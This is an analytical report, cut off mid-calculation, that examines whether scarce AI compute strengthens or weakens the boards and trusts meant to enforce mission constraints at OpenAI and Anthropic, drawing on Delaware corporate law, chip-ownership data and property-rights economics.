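# Compute Scarcity and Whether AI Labs Can Enforce Their Own Governance

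## Why might compute decide whether an AI lab can govern itself?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, raise money from investors who expect a return, but each has given certain people the power to put a public purpose ahead of that return. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the company's board. Both companies adopted these arrangements because they believed the profit motive alone would not keep a dangerous technology safe.

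Many legal scholars doubt that AI labs' governance arrangements can survive commercial pressure, partly because of compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that labs use to train and run their models. A frontier lab needs a great deal of compute and gets much of it from a few very large companies, some of which also own shares in the lab. When a board gives an order that the chief executive and staff do not want to follow, the outcome may depend on whether the chief executive and staff can get compute elsewhere, and from whom.

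### What a board can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses its officers, including the chief executive. According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), the board of a venture-backed start-up hires and fires senior managers, approves pay, stock options and the budget, and has a say in large decisions such as a sale of the company. Shareholders who hold a majority of the votes can normally remove a director, with or without a reason.

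Internal governance means the bodies and rules inside a lab that can overrule its managers. Boards leave most decisions to managers, and the boundary can be vague on important decisions. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit mandate giving Anthropic's board the last word on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a safety committee inside the nonprofit can still halt the release.

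### How a lab adds a mission

A mission constraint is a rule that requires a lab to put a stated public purpose ahead of profit or speed in some cases. A company can build in such a rule by putting a nonprofit in control of it. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and investors in the company it controls cannot vote them out. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that usually only the directors themselves and the state attorney general have standing to sue to enforce those duties.

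A trust can serve a similar purpose. Delaware law allows a charter to give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and a trust can hold that class. Anthropic's trustees choose four of its seven directors this way.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, changes directors' duties rather than how they are appointed. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both now PBCs. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions limit this duty. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. They satisfy the balancing duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only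 shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

No court had ruled on the duties of directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) until 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A PBC short of capital took convertible debt from two existing investors, whose stake would grow from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent on conversion. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal, and the court dismissed the claims, relying on the statute's protection for informed and disinterested directors. The plaintiffs complained mainly about money, so the ruling leaves open how a court would treat a claim that directors had neglected the mission.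 Few shareholders seem likely to bring such a claim, because the plaintiff would need a substantial stake and would have to object that the company pursued profit too keenly. A PBC charter therefore legally protects directors who favour the mission but does little to make them do so, and it gives them no bargaining power if somebody threatens to leave.

### Authority without enforceability

A constraint is enforceable if it still holds when the people it binds want to break it. Legal authority does not guarantee this. Suppose a board dismisses its chief executive for breaking a safety commitment, but the executive can hire most of the staff into a new company within the week, with equivalent machines available and customers willing to follow. The dismissal takes effect as soon as the directors vote, but the board is left with a brand, some patents, the old models and an office lease, while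 the work that worried it continues under people with no duty to the mission. Everyone involved can foresee this, so the board may never dismiss the executive, or may soon reverse its decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days, after what Fortune (2023) described as a blanket job guarantee from Microsoft to anyone who wanted to leave.

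*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction by defining control as identifiable people's effective capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping can still change the outcome. It calls a stop power that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". That standard is strict, because a power can deter people without anyone using it, but it is a fair warning against assuming that managers would obey a charter.

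Whether a board can enforce its decisions is also separate from whether those decisions are right. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) study directors and trustees who can override investors for the sake of a mission. They write that the standard critique is that such people do too little, giving way because the company needs investors' funds, strategic partners, its founders and the employees it pays in equity. Fried and Reiter also worry that people who answer to nobody will do too much and damage both the investors and the mission. A perfectly enforceable constraint would increase the danger of doing too much. The standard critique is the one relevant to compute, because investors, partners, founders and employees all supply something the lab would struggle to replace.

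### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this kind of pressure come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Employees exit by resigning and use voice by arguing, voting or signing petitions. A believable threat to leave makes others listen. But where leaving is very easy, the people who care most may go first, leaving nobody to argue. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and gives voice time to work.

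In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman reconsidered how he had weighed exit against voice. He had generally assumed that people lose nothing by leaving unless they feel loyalty, whereas voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. The assumption about exit is reasonable for a shopper changing brands but fits AI labs badly, because anyone who wants to keep building frontier models has to leave for a place that has compute.

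Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting an enormous set of numbers against huge quantities of text and other data, which occupies large clusters of chips for long periods. They need more chips to test ideas before training and still more to serve customers afterwards. Employees who leave take much of the know-how with them, but the company keeps the chips and, if the courts enforce its rights, the trained models. A team that leaves without a supplier of compute can write papers and raise money, but it cannot continue frontier work.

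A shortage of compute is a small obstacle for a single researcher, since rival labs already have data centres and compete hard for skilled people. What the researcher wants to do next matters more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives", while Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human intentions. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite both. Neither Coxon's exit nor Hubinger's use of voice required compute. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, the staff threatened exit to undo a decision of the board and carry on as before, so they needed somewhere to work. A shortage of compute ought therefore to hold back people who would leave in order to continue the work and barely affect those who leave in protest at it, which favours a board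 trying to slow the work down.

Founders who leave can take more with them, including a reputation that attracts money and colleagues who will follow. Former OpenAI employees, for example, founded Anthropic. But a new lab starts without the old lab's machines, and it can reach the frontier only if somebody supplies new ones. Founders who stay also tend to have an unusually strong voice. Stokel-Walker notes that Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters.

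A whole lab can be the unhappy party too. Its exit is to move its work to another supplier, and its voice is to renegotiate with the one it has. Leaving can severely disrupt its work. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Altman once told an interviewer OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Signing with several suppliers gives a lab more options for exit, but long contracts remove some of those options. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote an estimate from the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that sum is committed years ahead.

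### The claim and its converse

This report tests the claim that control over scarce compute decides whether a lab can enforce its internal governance. The claim has two versions, which lead to opposite conclusions.

In the first version, scarcity strengthens the board. The board controls the lab, and the lab owns its machines or holds the contracts for them, so anyone who defies the board and leaves loses access. Their outside option, the best alternative to staying, shrinks to a job under another lab's management or a long wait for capacity of their own. They are therefore more likely to accept an order they dislike and argue about it from inside. A shortage would then make a mission constraint enforceable in a way that the PBC statute does not.

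On the second version, scarcity weakens the board because someone else often controls the compute. A supplier with spare capacity can offer it to staff who threaten to leave, which makes the threat credible. It can also pressure the lab directly by attaching conditions to the next delivery of chips. Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* pointed to this risk in 2023, when it described OpenAI as dependent on Microsoft for both money and compute. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues more generally that labs weakened their shareholders to protect the mission, but then gave equity to employees and technology suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". It argues that these groups want profit as much as any shareholder does, and that they can cripple the company by withdrawing the scarce labour and compute they provide.

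Both versions of the argument assume that people who leave to continue the work need a compute supplier, but they disagree about whether a willing one exists. The degree of scarcity therefore tells us less about a board's power than it first appears. In the same shortage, a board could enforce its decision if every supplier's capacity were fully committed elsewhere, but not if one supplier had spare capacity and a reason to want the chief executive back.

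The first version predicts that people who leave a lab with money and talent will fail to reach the frontier, or reach it only after long delays, because they can't get chips. It also predicts that boards will hold firm against staff revolts that no compute supplier backs. The second version predicts that revolts will succeed once a supplier steps in, and that contracts will give suppliers some control over what a lab may do. It also predicts that labs will become more independent of an old partner soon after they find new sources of compute. Both versions would matter much less if money alone could buy the needed capacity at short notice, because power would then belong to whoever had the money.

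The evidence will be hard to interpret. A threat can work without being carried out, so a year without open conflict at a lab may mean that the staff had nowhere else to go, or that the board knew they could leave and gave no unwelcome orders. In 2023 Microsoft had a financial interest in OpenAI as well as the servers, and many of the employees who threatened to leave held valuable stakes of their own, so we would expect much the same behaviour whether equity or compute drove it. Voting rights, legal duties and loyalty to a chief executive may also explain some outcomes. The most useful cases would be those that separate compute from equity, such as a supplier with no shares that still gets a lab to do what it wants, or a large shareholder with no compute to offer that tries the same and fails.

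## How scarce is frontier compute, and who holds it?

Whether a dissenting team or a whole lab can switch suppliers depends on how much compute exists, how many companies sell it and how much other customers have reserved. In late 2026 the newest chips are hard to get, five American companies own most of the world's stock, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use.

### From chip design to rented machine

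Producing compute starts with designing an accelerator, a chip that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The five most important designers are Nvidia, whose accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs); Google, with its TPU; Amazon, with Trainium; AMD; and Huawei in China. A new design usually takes years to reach mass production.

All of these except Huawei rely mainly on one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University says in Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* that TSMC has "almost a monopoly". The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years.

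Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and they too need years to build a new factory. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects the memory shortage to be worse than any shortage of processors or power, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an online summary of an interview with him.

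The finished chips go into data centres, which many more companies can build. A site that draws more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, still takes about two to five years to build. The developer Crusoe aimed to bring its campus at Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, while Meta's larger Hyperion site has a lead time of four or five years. Epoch AI expects most projects to take closer to two years than five, because developers can put up several buildings at once.

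People disagree about how much electricity limits new data centres. Patel thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year without a crisis, with gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. De Silva lists energy and water as significant limits on new data centres, and Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) still calls power the bottleneck. Both views could be right, since a country can have enough electricity overall while a particular site waits years for a connection.

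Cloud companies rent out computing capacity. The largest, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, are called neoclouds, and Elon Musk has counted more than 200 of them. Installing chips in a building that already has power is fairly quick. It took CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The slow steps come before that, so when demand jumps, the industry can do little for a year or two except move machines from one customer to another.

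### Owners and users

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak calculation rate by that of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Real performance varies with the task, so the totals are approximate.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle a little over 1 million, according to Epoch AI figures republished by longform.social. Epoch AI calculates that these five companies owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

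The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier labs used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Lab | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where most of it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
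| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

The two labs in the table that are overseen by a foundation or a trust are also the only two that rent nearly all their compute, so each board has authority over its company but not over the machines the company uses.

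The five labs still used less than half of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers and people running freely downloadable models probably account for much of the rest. A large supplier that wanted to help a breakaway team could therefore take chips from less valuable work instead of waiting for new ones, provided it had not promised those chips to somebody else. xAI made such a transfer in 2026, when it rented a whole data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct rival.

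### Scarcity, concentration and lock-in

Compute is scarce when buyers want more of it than sellers can supply at the going price. It is concentrated when few sellers supply it. A lab is locked in when it cannot easily switch suppliers, because it has signed a long contract or written its software for one kind of chip. Each of these problems can exist without the others and affects a lab differently, though people often treat them as one.

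Rental prices suggest that scarcity eased after 2023 and then returned. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites an index on which the spot price of an H100 (the price without a long contract) fell by about 57 per cent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, partly because the chip was ageing. By May 2026, however, the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. On 7 September, the trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour, up 22 per cent in a month, according to Jeong (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. The newer H200 cost $4.56 and the B200 $6.75. Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's latest chips were apparently renting older ones instead. Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October, according to *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To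 21%* (Scott, 2026).

These figures come from different samples and do not form one series. The direction of rental prices over 2026 is clearer than their level. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in the same week in October, an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53.

Higher prices show that demand has grown faster than supply, but not that any buyers go without. The evidence of rationing is less complete. Axios reports that Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon order Nvidia chips years ahead, and that Anthropic has run short of compute, which can mean worse service for customers. Another sign is that CoreWeave's customers had committed to $132.5 billion of future service by the end of September, about ten times the revenue it expects for 2026, according to Dina (2026),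 in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. None of this gives a waiting time for a new customer, which presumably depends on the order's size and who is placing it.

The spot market is also small compared with the amount of compute a frontier lab uses. At $2.74 an hour, renting as much compute as SpaceXAI used in December 2025 would cost nearly $15 billion a year. EconoTimes' sample of advertised prices contained 36 listings.

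Scarcity makes a lab pay more or wait, and it makes staff think harder before leaving. But a seller can demand a say in how the lab governs itself only if that seller is hard to replace, which depends on how concentrated the market is. If hundreds of small sellers shared the market, none of them could make that demand.

Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. Epoch AI's ownership figures give roughly 1,250, which US competition authorities consider moderate. Chip fabrication would score far higher. The 1,250 figure also understates how few sellers a frontier lab can choose from, because Meta has no cloud business and few neoclouds can house several hundred thousand chips. Using several clouds only partly helps. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out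 that apparently rival products may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

Dependence on one chip supplier constrains a lab more than the people who leave it. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia promised to guarantee $105 billion of loans for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, and that OpenAI agreed in return to use only Nvidia equipment there. Even without an exclusivity agreement, engineers have to rewrite and retest software tuned for one kind of chip before it runs well on another, and Marciniak adds that security procedures and staff skills also make switching harder. A researcher who resigns is not bound by the lab's supply contracts, although someone who has worked only with TPUs will be most useful at a company that has them. Long contracts also protect a lab, since a supplier that has signed for five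 years cannot lawfully withdraw over a board decision it dislikes unless the contract allows it.

### Contracted capacity and running capacity

Announcements of compute deals usually give contracted capacity, the amount promised, but a lab can train only on machines that are running. At the end of June 2026, CoreWeave had about 3.7 gigawatts of power under contract and 1.5 gigawatts active, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave reports $2.58 billion Q2 2026 revenue amid infrastructure expansion*. Chip sales also exceed the number of chips in use. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in use if operators took one quarter to install them, or 12 million if they took two.

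Delays can also turn into legal disputes. Because power for a data centre in New Mexico was late, Oracle sent the site's developer a force majeure notice, which claims that events outside Oracle's control excuse it from its obligations. Dong, relaying The Information's reporting in Wallstreetcn, writes that the lenders believed Oracle would owe rent even if the power never came.

Compute providers have to pay for chips and buildings before earning anything from them. Hyperscalers can use profits from their other businesses, while neoclouds mostly borrow. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave made $207 million in operating income but had $846 million in interest costs on about $46.9 billion of debt. Its bonds fell to distressed levels in October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). The company then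 ruled out further unsecured borrowing by its parent company through 2027 at current interest rates. It is turning instead to its customers, from whom it expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months.

CoreWeave's loans also carry a timing risk. Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) describes a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it, so CoreWeave will have to rent out the chips again at the market price at that time. In a note summarised by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026), analysts calculate that delivering one quarter late can push a neocloud project's return below its cost of capital.

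A neocloud in this position can hardly defy a large lab, because it needs the lab's prepayments and borrows against the lab's contract. Neoclouds are therefore unlikely to put pressure on a lab's board. They should also be eager to serve anyone who can pay in advance, including a well-funded group that has just walked out of a lab. Feeley expects many neoclouds to fail and richer companies to buy their powered sites cheaply. Labs would then have fewer, stronger suppliers to choose from.

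### Can the builders still borrow?

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its evidence is Anthropic's $50 billion building programme, announced in November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind that programme.

Most of the debt pays for chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion in stages, buys racks of Google TPUs as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who have a claim on the racks if the payments stop. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, has agreed to cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5 per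 cent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not cover. Only part of that difference reflects Broadcom's promise, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. A further $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. The tenant is Fluidstack, a company that supplies Anthropic, and Google bears part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

The borrowers arranged much of this before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026. Epoch AI infers that labs with more revenue should be able to finance bigger projects, at least while suppliers are willing to share the risk.

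Lenders have become warier since August. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported in October that lenders wanted high interest rates to finance an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. A developer building a data centre for Meta had to offer investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*, even though Meta's own credit is good. After a sharp fall in technology shares, Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported on 9 November that some lenders were reluctant to finance new deals even with Google or Anthropic backing them. This reluctance directly challenges Epoch AI's argument, which relies on such backing.

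The headline of a sponsored article on The Information goes further and calls capital, not compute, the real bottleneck. The neocloud executives quoted in the article are less sure. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that markets would always finance construction for customers with good credit, and Charles Fisher of Lambda thought the problem could be more about timing, since demand arrives faster than anyone can build data centres.

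Reuters' sources described a change only a few days old, and the retreat was sharpest for neoclouds and other weak borrowers. Nebius, for example, dropped a planned bond issue in October but still borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup by pledging assets. Goldman Sachs projects that hyperscalers will issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, compared with $250 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's conclusion probably still holds for a lab with large revenues and a supplier willing to guarantee its debts, though at a higher borrowing cost. It is less likely to hold for a new lab that has neither.

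Guarantees also give suppliers influence that ownership figures don't show. A lab that needs Broadcom, Google or Nvidia to guarantee its debts needs that company's goodwill even when it rents the machines from someone else. The guarantees can also be conditional. Technopolis News reports that Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of compute are under way.

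### What could end the shortage

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 alone. The leading labs have outgrown the total supply by taking a larger share of it, which they cannot do indefinitely. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share reaches 40 per cent in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

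The shortage could end sooner if demand disappoints. Builders who respond to today's prices will finish in 2028 or later, many at about the same time, and a glut could follow. A credit squeeze would stop some new building, but it would also leave some labs unable to pay for the compute they wanted.

Efficiency gains may also ease the scarcity. Chips deliver roughly 30 per cent more computation per dollar each year, and better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability has therefore fallen quickly, and a small team can now do work that once needed a frontier lab's machines.

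Reaching the frontier does not get cheaper in the same way, because the frontier is the best that anyone can build at the time, and the labs with the most chips benefit from the same improvements. Suppose a lab has ten times as much compute as a team that has left it, and a new method makes training three times as efficient. Both can now train as though they had three times as many chips, so the lab still has a tenfold advantage. If the lab then quadruples its compute and the team adds none, the advantage becomes fortyfold. The team could catch up if it found a better method and kept it secret, or if extra compute stopped improving models much.

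Cheaper models can also increase demand for chips, because more people use the models. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, roughly five times what it was when the year began.

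## In theory, does scarcity strengthen a board or weaken it?

Scarce compute can strengthen or weaken a board, depending mainly on whether the company that holds the machines is free to rent them to people who leave the lab. Economists worked out most of the reasoning decades ago, using examples such as printing presses, a yacht and an advertising agency.

### Decisions the contract doesn't cover

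A cloud agreement can fix the price, the number of chips and the delivery date. It is unlikely to cover what happens if the lab's board orders a training run to stop and half the engineers ask the same cloud company for machines of their own. Nearly all contracts have gaps like this, and economists call them incomplete.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights of control, which cover everything else. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual rights. Suppose a publisher has paid a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, the book sells well, and the contract doesn't mention a second print run. The printer owns the press and so decides whether to do one. The two will probably agree to it, since both can gain, but the printer can charge more than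 if the publisher owned the press. Ownership therefore changes how the two divide the gains even when it doesn't change what they do.

By the same reasoning, a lab that rents compute has only the rights its contracts and the law give it. The cloud company decides everything else, which normally includes whether to accept a former employee of the lab as a customer.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as a single power, the power to exclude others from an asset. They argue that this gives the owner indirect power over people, because workers who need a particular machine to be productive have a reason to please whoever controls access to it.

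Hart and Moore illustrate this with a yacht, a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is useful only on this yacht and only to this customer, who values it at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the consent of the skipper and the customer. An equal three-way split gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover the 100. If the customer owns the yacht, anyone can replace the skipper, so the chef has to bargain only with the customer. An equal split then gives the chef 120, which is enough to make learning the cuisine worthwhile.

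People generally get less from a bargain when they need more people's consent. A board that owned its data centres would have to bargain only with its staff, but one that rents them also has to bargain with the cloud company. A renting board can cancel a departing engineer's login, but it can't normally stop the cloud company from opening a new account for that engineer.

Hart and Moore also distinguish control of an asset from the right to its profits, which people can trade by contract without changing who controls the asset. A cloud company with no shares in a lab could therefore have power over it, and a large shareholder with no machines to offer might have less power than its stake suggests.

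### Hold-up

Hold-up means extracting better terms from a partner who has already made investments worth little elsewhere. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine a printer who installs a press for a publisher at a rent of $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to pay off and $1,500 a day to run, so the printer just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service.

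Once the press is in place, the first publisher can refuse to pay more than, say, $3,600 a day. The printer loses money at that price but would lose more by switching to the second publisher. The printer could lose up to $2,000 a day this way. Without a second publisher, it could lose up to $3,000 a day, because moving the press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day after running costs.

The printer can also hold up the publisher by threatening to remove the press. Klein and colleagues point out that the threat is credible even if removal would be illegal, because the publisher would be badly harmed before a court could intervene. They suggest that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't, because a book can wait for another printer. A frontier lab is more like a newspaper when it serves customers, who expect answers within seconds. Training can wait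 a little longer, but the lab might lose its lead if the delay lasted some months.

Hold-up doesn't require a monopoly. A lab that chose freely among several cloud companies can still be locked in once it has moved its work to one of them. A supplier that has built a campus for one lab can likewise become dependent on that lab. Klein and colleagues focused on prices, but the same threat could win other concessions, including the return of a dismissed chief executive.

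Companies that foresee hold-up spend money to avoid it. The publisher in the example might pay for a standby press it would not otherwise need. A lab that keeps its software working on two kinds of chip gets similar protection, but this takes extra engineering.

### Access as a source of power

The theory of ownership works well for machines, but nobody can own a researcher, so the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales looked for other sources of power inside a company. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), they proposed that a company can control people by regulating their access to a critical resource, such as a machine, idea or person that production depends on. They argued this can work better than giving people ownership. Access gives people power only if they make the right investment, such as learning to use the resource well, whereas an owner has some power regardless.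 Ownership can also weaken the incentive to specialise.

Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, describe how investors in the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left and took many senior executives and some important clients with him. The investors still owned the company, but those executives and clients had come to depend on Saatchi more than on the agency.

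Rajan and Zingales think easier finance has made such departures more common, because a team that can raise money can buy the same equipment and start again. They cite a finding that 71 per cent of the companies on the Inc. 500, a list of fast-growing young firms, were started by people who exploited an opportunity created by a previous employer.

A shortage of compute partly reverses this change, because money alone may not buy the equipment soon enough. In theory, that helps whoever controls access to the machines, which may not be the board. The cloud company controls the lab's access, and the lab's managers usually decide how many chips each team gets. A researcher whose project depends on the chief executive's goodwill has little reason to side with directors who don't allocate chips.

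Rajan and Zingales criticise boards for this kind of neglect. They write that Saatchi's directors should have involved themselves much earlier in details such as who reported to whom and who saw which clients, because leaving these decisions to managers gave away power the directors later needed. In *The Governance of the New Enterprise*, they argue more generally that corporate governance should focus more on how a company gets the power to motivate its people and less on conflicts between managers and shareholders. At an AI lab, this would mean that the board itself would approve large allocations of compute.

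Rajan and Zingales acknowledge that such close involvement may not be worthwhile. Their alternative is to give employees shares only if they stay. These shares make leaving expensive, but they also give employees a financial reason to oppose a safety rule that would reduce the company's value.

### When would staff accept an order they dislike?

Suppose a board imposes a mission constraint and the staff consider rebuilding the project elsewhere. They accept the constraint if

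u ≥ pV − k

where u is their payoff from staying under the constraint, V is the value to them of the rebuilt project, p is their chance of obtaining compute for it, and k is the cost of moving. That cost includes lost time, legal risk and any shares they forfeit. Rearranging the condition shows that they stay as long as p is no higher than (u + k)/V. If staying is worth 40, the rebuilt project 80 and moving costs 10, they leave only if their chance of getting compute is above 62.5 per cent.

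Scarcity lowers p for a team that has no supplier. But a supplier's offer can raise p almost to 1 during the same shortage, and can also lower k if the supplier promises to match people's pay. Scarcity may also raise V, because a team that gets compute will face fewer competitors. If V rose from 80 to 120 in the example, the staff would leave whenever p was above about 42 per cent.

The condition assumes that people who fail to get compute end up with nothing. In practice, many could take a job at a rival lab. If that job is worth F, they stay only if

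u ≥ pV + (1 − p)F − k

If F is 30 and everything else keeps its original value, the threshold falls from 62.5 to 40 per cent. A rival lab that is hiring therefore weakens a board, even if that lab would never support a breakaway project.

An engineer who leaves alone would also gain little from the rebuilt project, so each person's decision depends on how many colleagues will go. An offer to hire everyone helps solve both this problem and the shortage of machines.

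The condition leaves out the supplier's own interest. A supplier will want something in return for its machines, and the board can make it an offer too.

### A bargain between the board, the staff and a supplier

Let B be the board, which holds the company's name, trained models and contracts. Let S be the staff, including the chief executive, and let C be a compute supplier. Together they can produce something worth 100. How they divide it depends on what each could do without the others.

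Hart and Moore divide the gains using the Shapley value, a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Suppose the three parties arrive in a random order, with all six orders equally likely. A party's Shapley value is the average, over the six orders, of what its arrival adds to the value that those already present could produce. The arrivals are imaginary, since the formula assumes that all three will cooperate in the end, but they provide a way to measure how much the others need each party.

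The table gives illustrative values for each group in three situations. Compute is equally scarce in the last two columns, which differ only in whether the supplier may serve staff who leave.

| Who cooperates | Abundant compute | Scarce compute, supplier free | Scarce compute, supplier restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| S alone | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and S | 100 | 10 | 10 |
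| B and C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| S and C | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When compute is abundant, anyone can rent it at the market price, which is already subtracted from these values. The supplier therefore adds nothing and gets 0. The board adds 20 if it arrives before the staff and 100 − 60 = 40 if it arrives after them. The two orders are equally likely, so the board's share is the average, 30. The staff add 60 if they arrive before the board and 80 if they arrive after it, so their share is 70.

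When compute is scarce and the supplier is free to serve leavers, the six orders work out as follows.

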